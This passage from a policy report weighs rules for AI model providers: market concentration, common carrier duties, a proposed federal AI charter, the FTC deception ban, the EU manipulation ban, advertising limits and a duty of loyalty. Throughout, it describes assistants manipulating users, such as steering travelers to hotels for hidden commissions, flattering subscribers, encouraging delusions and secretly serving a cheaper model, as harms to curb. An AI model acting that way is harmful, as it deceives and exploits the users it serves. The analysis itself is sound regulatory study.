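The estimate that three providers received 88% of API spending in 2025 comes from Menlo Ventures, which has a conflict of interest because it has invested in Anthropic, the company it ranks first. The estimate also excludes companies' use of downloadable models on their own machines.

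Such models trailed the most powerful commercial ones in 2023, according to Vipra and Korinek, but in February 2026 Brookings expected performance gaps between models to narrow.

Vipra and Korinek also argue that the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly because training is expensive and a company that has trained one model can make others more cheaply. Skilled researchers, data and computing power are also scarce, which makes it hard for newcomers to catch up. Training a model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost more than $100 million, according to an estimate cited in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025).

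A single provider's cost advantage shrinks as the market grows, if the cost of training stays the same. Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion a year, that each million tokens costs $4 to produce, and that customers want 500 trillion tokens a year. A single provider would spend an average of $6 per million tokens, while each of five equal providers would spend $14. If demand grew tenfold, the averages would fall to $4.20 and $5, and customers would lose little by having five suppliers. If the cost of training also grew tenfold, the averages would return to $6 and $14.

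A natural monopoly is more likely if training costs keep pace with demand. Both have grown quickly in recent years, so the outcome is hard to predict. Vipra and Korinek expected strong competition among models behind the frontier. Customers who don't need the newest model already have many suppliers, since any company with enough computers can run a downloadable one. For now the market looks like an oligopoly whose members still have to compete for customers.

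### Compliance costs and size thresholds

A rule that costs every company the same amount can entrench large ones. If audits, records and lawyers cost a provider $5 million a year, that is 0.025% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 50% for one that takes in $10 million.

Ramzanali and Rajan's draft neutrality law has no exemption for small providers. A small company could follow its posting rules at little cost, since providers already publish API prices, but would find it expensive to prove in court that it had treated similar customers alike. The speed audit that Besanson and Celani propose covers only gatekeepers, which avoids most of this problem.

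Thresholds can also discourage growth. Suppose the $5 million burden falls only on providers with more than $100 million in revenue. A company with $99 million in revenue and a 20% profit margin makes $19.8 million. Above the threshold, it would need $124 million in revenue to make the same profit, so it might prefer to stay small or sell itself to one of the leaders. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by phasing the duties in.

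Small companies sometimes do better in politics than in the market. Stigler notes that when the government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%. Lawmakers may therefore be willing to exempt small AI providers. But exemptions can also protect existing companies. Coglianese, in *Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, points out that any rule that spares established firms raises the relative costs of new ones. For example, an AI law that exempted models already on sale from testing would raise the relative costs of new providers.

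### How each duty would affect newcomers

The **duty to serve** would probably hurt the leading providers most, because they have the models that competitors want. If it covered any lawful use, a newcomer could buy a leader's answers and train its own model on them. That would narrow the leader's advantage, but it would also reduce the reward for spending billions on a better model. Leaders might then sell their best models only inside their own products, if the law let them. The duty would also burden small providers, which would need staff to screen suspicious customers and handle appeals.

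The nondiscrimination duty could make it easier for a newcomer to win customers on price. Suppose a leading provider has 100 similar customers who each pay $1 million a year, and a newcomer offers one of them the same service for $900,000. Without the duty, the leader could keep that customer by cutting its price by $100,000. Under the duty, it would have to give all 100 the same cut, which would cost $10 million a year, so it would rather lose the customer. The duty would also apply to the newcomer, but it has few customers.

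Carrier duties would also discourage the leading companies from undercutting each other. OpenAI would hesitate to offer one large customer a lower price than Anthropic's if it then had to lower everyone's price. Customers could end up paying more on average, as some long-haul rail shippers seem to have done after the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887.

Application developers would benefit from equal speed and access, though large ones might lose discounts they now negotiate. The effect on investment is uncertain. Providers that could not favor their own apps would earn less from them and might spend less on training. Studies of net neutrality abroad also suggest that access rules can reduce investment. A newcomer that sells only a model would not lose income this way because it has no apps to favor.

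**Price regulation** is the duty most likely to entrench the leaders. In the earlier example, the average cost per million tokens was $6 for a single provider and $14 for each of five equal providers. If a regulator set a cap of $8 based on the largest company's costs, that company would still make a comfortable profit, but smaller companies could not cover the cost of training. Even a generous cap reduces the profit that attracts newcomers. Developers would pay less at first, but they would have fewer providers to turn to when the service got worse.

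A minimum price would also protect the leading companies, because it would stop more efficient newcomers from undercutting them. No one discussed here proposes a minimum price for AI, but established companies could later ask for one by accusing newcomers of selling below cost. A commission that already set maximum prices would have the staff and legal powers to consider the request.

Structural separation mainly burdens companies that work in several layers of the AI business. Most newcomers work in only one, so it would affect them little. It could still stop a successful model startup from releasing its own assistant, which some newcomers might hope to use to pay for training.

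### When a rule for competition raises the provider's profit

A leading provider's support for a rule does not prove that the rule hurts competition or users. Qian and colleagues built a mathematical model in which one provider sells to two competing application developers. The developers pay the provider to fine-tune its AI model, or train it further on their own data, and again each time their customers use it. Harvey, for instance, fine-tunes OpenAI's models on legal data.

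They found that, in this model, policies to strengthen competition over quality always benefit consumers, raise the provider's profit and reduce the developers' profits. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Two companies sell legal assistants, and each spends $1 million on fine-tuning from the same provider. A new rule makes them publish reliable accuracy scores, so lawyers can see which assistant is better. Each company now spends $3 million to keep up with the other. Lawyers get better assistants, but the companies still split the market the same way, and each has $2 million less. The provider sells $6 million of fine-tuning instead of $2 million.

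Policies that strengthen price competition had less predictable effects. They could raise developers' profits and reduce the provider's, or leave everyone better off. They helped consumers only when computing power or data preparation was expensive, because lower prices can give developers less reason to improve their products.

The model has only one provider, so it cannot show whether a rule would keep a second provider out. It also assumes that consumers value quality, but they may reward flattering answers as if they were good ones. If so, the developers would spend the extra money making their assistants more pleasing.

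### The leading companies' calls for regulation

Big AI companies have asked for regulation for years. Vipra and Korinek noted in 2023 that OpenAI had done so, and listed lobbying for favorable rules among the ways leading companies might deter new entrants. On December 2, 2026, Axios wrote that the most powerful AI companies were "begging to be slowed down or stopped", naming Anthropic and OpenAI. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted the article and suggested that perhaps the companies simply wanted to cement their position and block new competitors.

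Both explanations could be true of the same company. Its leaders may sincerely fear that AI will escape human control and also notice that strict rules would be harder for a startup to meet. The kind of rule a company asks for is better evidence of capture than its motives are. Capture theory would predict support for licences that every developer needs, or for costly tests that apply only to new models, but not for limits that bind the leaders while leaving smaller companies free to catch up. Axios reported a concern about losing control of AI, not about access to APIs, and companies that call for safety rules may still oppose carrier duties.

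### The proposal for federal AI charters

The proposal closest to the old licensing systems comes from a critic of the industry. On October 1, 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, released a framework for a National AI Charter Act, modeled on the oversight of national banks. It is an outline and not yet a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the main terms:

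- An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter. A new federal authority would approve smaller ones.
- Every charter would need approval again after ten years.
- A company could own AI infrastructure, such as chips and cloud computing, or AI systems, but not both.
- Chartered companies could not take part in search or social media, or own businesses in retail, banking, pharmaceuticals and some other industries.
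- High-risk systems would need federal approval before release, and inspectors could order a shutdown.

The separation rules would affect the largest companies most. Google, for example, has a search engine, a cloud business and its own models, and would have to give something up. Jayapal says the aim is to stop chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them. This would also give independent model companies a fairer chance to buy computing power.

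The charter itself, though, could protect the leading companies. Small companies would not be exempt. They would apply to a different authority, and a startup would need permission before it had any revenue to pay the fees. A successful startup would soon need approval from Congress. Windsurf, which OpenAI was ready to buy for $3 billion, would have been over the limit that triggers this requirement if it counted as an AI company, a term the framework doesn't define.

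Much would depend on how the authority judged applications. Trucking licences became valuable because the Interstate Commerce Commission considered whether a newcomer would harm existing truckers. An authority that looked only at safety, and had to decide within a fixed time, would exclude fewer companies. The framework allows either approach, and a company with a large lobbying staff could influence the choice more than a startup could.

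The ten-year renewal would also give large providers a strong interest in what voters think of them, because their right to operate would depend on a vote in Congress. Their assistants would be answering questions from those same voters, as would the assistants of a provider whose prices a commission sets.

The ban on owning businesses in other industries would remove some reasons for self-preferencing, since an AI company could not steer users to a shop it owned. But it would not need to own a hotel to take a commission from it. The framework would give companies a legal duty to prevent public harm, though whether that duty covered hidden commissions would depend on the final wording and the new authority's interpretation.

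## Rules aimed at manipulation itself

Making model providers common carriers could weaken the law that now forbids some hidden commissions, because carrier services are exempt from the Federal Trade Commission's ban on deception. How much protection users would lose would depend on how Congress wrote the common carrier law.

### The exemption for common carriers

Congress wrote the exemption into the 1914 law that created the FTC. The Interstate Commerce Commission already regulated railroads, and Congress did not want two agencies giving the same companies conflicting orders. In 1938 it extended the exemption to carriers under the Communications Act, which covers telephone companies. According to the FCC's *Brief of the Federal Communications Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2017), an AT&T vice president had proposed this change two years earlier.

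In 2007 AT&T offered iPhone customers unlimited mobile data for a flat fee. From 2011 it slowed the connections of those who used more than a certain amount, even when the network was not busy. The FTC sued in 2014, alleging that AT&T had not properly told customers about the slowdown. Mobile data was not a carrier service at the time, but AT&T argued that the exemption covered its whole business because it was a telephone company and therefore a carrier.

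Three judges of the Ninth Circuit appeals court accepted this argument in 2016, but eleven judges of the same court rejected it in February 2018. In *FTC v. AT&T Mobility LLC*, McKeown (2018) wrote for the eleven and noted that the Act exempts banks outright, but carriers only if they are "subject to" the laws on carriers. Carriers already had other businesses when the Act passed in 1914, and some ran amusement parks. The court held that the exemption protects a carrier only while it is providing a carrier service.

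If Congress made API access a carrier service, the FTC could still sue Google over its shopping ads, but it would lose its authority over the carrier service itself, as it did with broadband. After the FCC made broadband a carrier service in 2015, the FTC could still pursue AT&T for what it had done before, as Justia's *FTC v. AT&T Mobility, LLC* (2018) notes, but not for what it did afterward. The FCC adopted its own privacy rules for broadband in 2016, and Congress repealed them the next spring. From then until June 2018, when the FTC got its authority back, neither the FTC nor the FCC's new rules protected broadband customers, though a more general duty of confidentiality still applied.

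For AI, the effect would depend on which services the law covered. If it covered only API access, the FTC could still act when a provider secretly took a hotel commission through its own assistant. But it could not act if a provider promised developers its newest model and quietly answered their requests with a cheaper one. If the law also covered assistants, the FTC could not act on the hotel commission either.

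Calling model providers "common carriers" would not by itself trigger the exemption. Under govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, it applies to carriers subject to the Communications Act or to federal law on railroads and other surface transport, including any Acts that amend or supplement them. Congress could therefore avoid the exemption by putting the AI duties in a separate law. A court might still treat that law as a supplement to the Communications Act, so it would be safer to state that model providers remain subject to the FTC's ban on deception. If Congress wanted the FCC to regulate providers instead, it would have to give the FCC a similar ban to enforce that protected users as well as developers.

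Without such a sentence, Congress could put the FTC in charge of making providers treat developers equally, as Ramzanali and Rajan suggest it might, while also preventing the agency from punishing providers that lie to developers.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union has banned some manipulation by AI directly. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, starting with harmful manipulation and deception, followed by the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. Both bans took effect in February 2025. The ban on manipulation applies only if all of these are true:

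- The AI system uses techniques that people cannot consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The techniques appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision.
- The person makes a decision that she would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The last condition, significant harm, excludes most favoritism. If the woman in Lisbon pays €40 too much for a noisy room, her loss is hardly significant. The ban also covers harm to groups, so a regulator might try adding up the losses of a million travelers, but it would then have to show that the same technique had misled them all.

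The woman who put her savings into a café with no budget for rent suffered significant harm, but the praise was a by-product of ordinary training, which is hard to call a purposefully manipulative technique. The ban better fits the payday lenders in Wu and colleagues' experiment. An assistant that steers people in financial trouble toward very expensive loans could also break the second ban, which covers exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

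The ban could make manipulation less profitable, whether the money comes from commissions, ads or subscriptions, because the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with $35 billion in annual revenue, which OpenAI has projected for 2026, the maximum would be $2.45 billion. If such a company could earn $500 million a year by steering users, and expected to be caught within a year or not at all, steering would be profitable only if the chance of the maximum fine was below about one in five. If it expected to go five years without being caught, it would earn $2.5 billion, slightly more than the maximum fine.

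Enforcement of the EU's AI Act has barely begun. The Commission and national authorities started on August 2, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Since then, the Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the first test of these powers concerns incidents inside AI labs rather than manipulation of users.

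Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in September that it had finished its first checks on prohibited AI practices, including in telemarketing (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026).

Regulators may at least have plenty of time to investigate. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the EU's AI Office five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart the five years, up to a total of ten years.

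The Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act, which would deal with manipulative website design, addictive features and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. It held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for late 2026. Parliament and the member governments would then have to agree on a text, so the rules are probably years away. The act could reduce what a provider gains by pressuring subscribers to stay, particularly if it did not require proof of significant harm.

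### Limits on advertising in chatbots

Lawmakers could also restrict advertising, which would reduce providers' ad revenue and weaken their reason to prolong conversations. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) reports that Senator Edward Markey questioned seven major AI companies about their advertising safeguards this year. He also introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot advertising to minors.

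OpenAI already shows no ads in ChatGPT to users it believes are under 18, so for that product the bill would mainly turn company policy into law. Enforcement would depend on how well companies can tell a user's age. The bill would not stop a provider from flattering a teenager so that her parents keep paying for a subscription.

A limit on advertising also needs a definition of advertising. Qiu and Mei distinguish four levels of commercial influence. An assistant paid by a mattress company might recommend its mattress by name, speak more favorably of foam mattresses in general, send the user to a particular shop's checkout page, or persuade her over several months that she should replace her mattress every few years. An inspector can count product mentions, but the other three kinds of influence are much harder to detect. A strict limit on visible ads could push advertisers toward these unless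 the law banned them too.

Limits on ads can also make the service worse, because ads help pay for it. Ji and colleagues model a single company that offers several plans, each with its own quality, price and amount of advertising. Advertising brings in money, and brings in more when the service is better, but it also makes the service less useful. In the model,

useful quality = quality × (1 − *δ* × ad level)

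where the ad level runs from 0 to 1 and *δ* measures how much damage ads do. In one example *δ* is 0.9, so the maximum amount of advertising destroys 90% of the value of the service. If the law limits the ad level to 0.78, advertising destroys about 70%. A service with a quality of 10 is then worth about 3 to the user instead of 1. The company earns less from ads and spends less on quality, but if quality falls to 8, say, the user still gets 2.4.

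This is how the totals came out for consumers in that example, measured as the value they got from the service minus what they paid:

| Advertising rule | Total benefit to consumers |
|---|---|
| No limit | 0.032 |
| Limit of 0.78 | 0.049 |
| Complete ban | 0.042 |

Consumers as a group were about 18% better off under the limit than under a ban. Subscribers who saw no ads also benefited, because once the cheaper plans improved, the company had to charge less for the ad-free plan to keep people from switching to them.

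But a limit can be too strict. As the limit fell further below the best level, the company stopped offering a useful service to most of the people who valued it least, and at one point consumers were worse off than under a complete ban. In other versions of the model, even a slight limit hurt consumers. An intermediate limit is best only under some conditions, and a regulator would need to know a lot about the market to find it.

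The model also assumes that users notice how much worse the service has become. If they don't notice that a sponsor influenced an answer, they will pay as much as before, and the company will have less reason to limit that influence. The case for limiting hidden advertising is therefore stronger than the model suggests. More encouragingly, the model predicts that as computing costs fall, the company will improve its service and show fewer ads to some users, though its total ad revenue can still rise.

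### A duty of loyalty to the user

Lawyers, trustees and investment advisers owe their clients a duty of loyalty, which means they may not put their own interests first. Some American privacy scholars want to impose a similar duty on companies that hold people's data. Lawmakers could apply it to AI assistants too.

This duty could affect nearly every way of profiting from manipulation. A provider would breach it by recommending a worse hotel for a commission, by favoring its own calendar app against the user's interest, or by exploiting a subscriber's loneliness when she tries to cancel. Proving a breach would not require showing significant harm or, in the calendar example, a payment.

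The duty would also make it easier for users to prove their cases. Courts often require a trustee who profited from a deal to justify it. A provider that earned a commission on the Lisbon hotel might similarly have to show that its assistant would have recommended the hotel anyway. It could do so by comparing the assistant's answers with and without the commission, a test the traveler cannot run.

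But users could sign away a duty of loyalty. Clients can often consent to an adviser's conflicts of interest, and a provider could put such consent in its terms of service. McKeown cites a 1913 Supreme Court decision that a common carrier, when acting as one, could not use a contract to escape liability for its own negligence. Lawmakers could similarly make the duty of loyalty impossible to waive, at least for hidden commissions.

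Sycophancy would be harder to judge. A beginner who asks for encouragement with her first story may be better off with generous praise, and a loyal assistant might give it. Someone who wants to hear that she was right about her sister may be worse off if the assistant agrees. A court would have to decide whether loyalty means doing what the user asks or what is good for her. Requiring assistants to do what is good for her could make them overbearing.

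Lawmakers would also have to decide who owes the duty of loyalty. If an independent travel site tells a model to favor certain airlines, the company running the site is disloyal to its customers. If the bias comes from the model's training, that company may not know about it, and the model's provider has no direct relationship with the traveler. A law that covered only the company running the assistant would miss the second case.

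### Rules on the use of customer data

In the e-book experiment, the models persuaded people partly by matching sponsored books to what each person had said about themselves. If providers could not use personal information this way, their models might be less persuasive, and the providers would earn less from commissions and targeted ads.

The Communications Act generally allows American telephone companies to use records of a customer's calls only to provide the service the records come from, unless she agrees to another use. Without her consent, a company that sees that she often calls divorce lawyers may not sell that fact to an advertiser.

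The telephone privacy rule protects information such as whom a customer called and how often, but not what she said, which other laws cover. It would be too narrow for AI, because the most valuable information an AI provider has is what users say.

It would also be too loose. To find a traveler a quiet hotel, an assistant needs to know that she is a light sleeper. The provider could use the same fact to make a sponsored hotel sound perfect and claim that it was only providing the service. A stricter rule would let the assistant use what she said to answer her, but not to choose ads or decide how to present a sponsored product.

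Such a rule could also reduce flattery, but only if it limited what assistants remember. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models wrongly agreed with users more often when they had a profile of the user. Many people would want to keep an assistant's memory, and most would probably agree to its use if the law let them. How the law requires companies to get consent matters a great deal. The FCC once required telephone companies to get customers' permission before using their records for marketing, but in 1999 a federal appeals court found that this violated the companies' freedom of speech. The FCC then let companies use the records to market their own communications services unless customers objected.

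Advertising may make some users more careful on their own. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants, 27% of whom said they would be less willing to use personalization if the assistant introduced ads. A provider that expected this would have some reason to keep personal information from advertisers, though people may not act as they say they will in surveys.

### Lawsuits over harm

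People can also sue after an assistant has harmed them. So far, most of the pressure has been on companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases, a €5 million fine in Italy and a complaint to the FTC, all within 14 months. A California law now lets people harmed by companion chatbots sue the companies without waiting for a regulator.

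Larger companies face suits as well. According to Tech Policy Press, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had falsely presented ChatGPT as safe and that the chatbot had encouraged delusions. Encouraging delusions is close to sycophancy, since an assistant that agrees with everything will also agree with a delusion.

Lawsuits don't reduce what a provider earns from manipulation, but they add a cost when it goes badly wrong. In the earlier example, flattery added about $36 to the value of each subscriber, or $36 million for a million subscribers. If it also contributed to five deaths, and each led to a $10 million settlement, the company would lose money on the flattery. (The number of deaths and the settlements are invented.)

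A company in that position could stop flattering users altogether, or it could train the assistant to recognize the few users in danger and keep flattering the rest, which would be cheaper. The second option would save lives but leave most of the sycophancy in place. Lawsuits are even less useful against favoritism, because few people would hire a lawyer over €40. Travelers could sue as a group, but each received a different answer, and most would not know that the assistant had steered them.

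Carrier status could make these suits harder to win. Courts have generally not held telephone companies responsible for what people say on their lines, and a model provider classified as a carrier might claim the same protection. The argument would be weak because the model writes the words itself, and lawmakers could rule it out in the same provision that preserves the FTC's authority.

### How the rules compare

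The table compares the carrier duties with the other rules, including a version of the nondiscrimination duty that would apply to an assistant's answers.

| Rule | Harmful persuasion | Favoritism | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to serve | May protect customers who manipulate | Little effect | No direct effect |
| Nondiscrimination among customers | No direct effect | Indirect, through competition | Indirect, in either direction |
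| Nondiscrimination in answers | Little effect | Strong, if there is a fair benchmark | Could cover assistants that side with whoever asks |
| Price regulation | Helps only if a revenue cap counts commissions | Same | Helps only if a revenue cap counts ads |
| FTC ban on deception | Covers lies and hidden sponsors | Covers hidden payments | Little effect |
| EU ban on manipulation | Covers significant harm | Rarely harmful enough | Unclear |
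| Advertising limits | Reduce sponsors' influence | Miss the provider's own products | Weaken the reward for long conversations |
| Duty of loyalty | Covers it | Covers it, including the provider's own products | Covers it in principle, but hard to judge |
| Customer-data rules | Make it less effective | Little effect | Help if they limit memory |
| Lawsuits | Deter severe harm | Losses usually too small | Deter severe harm |
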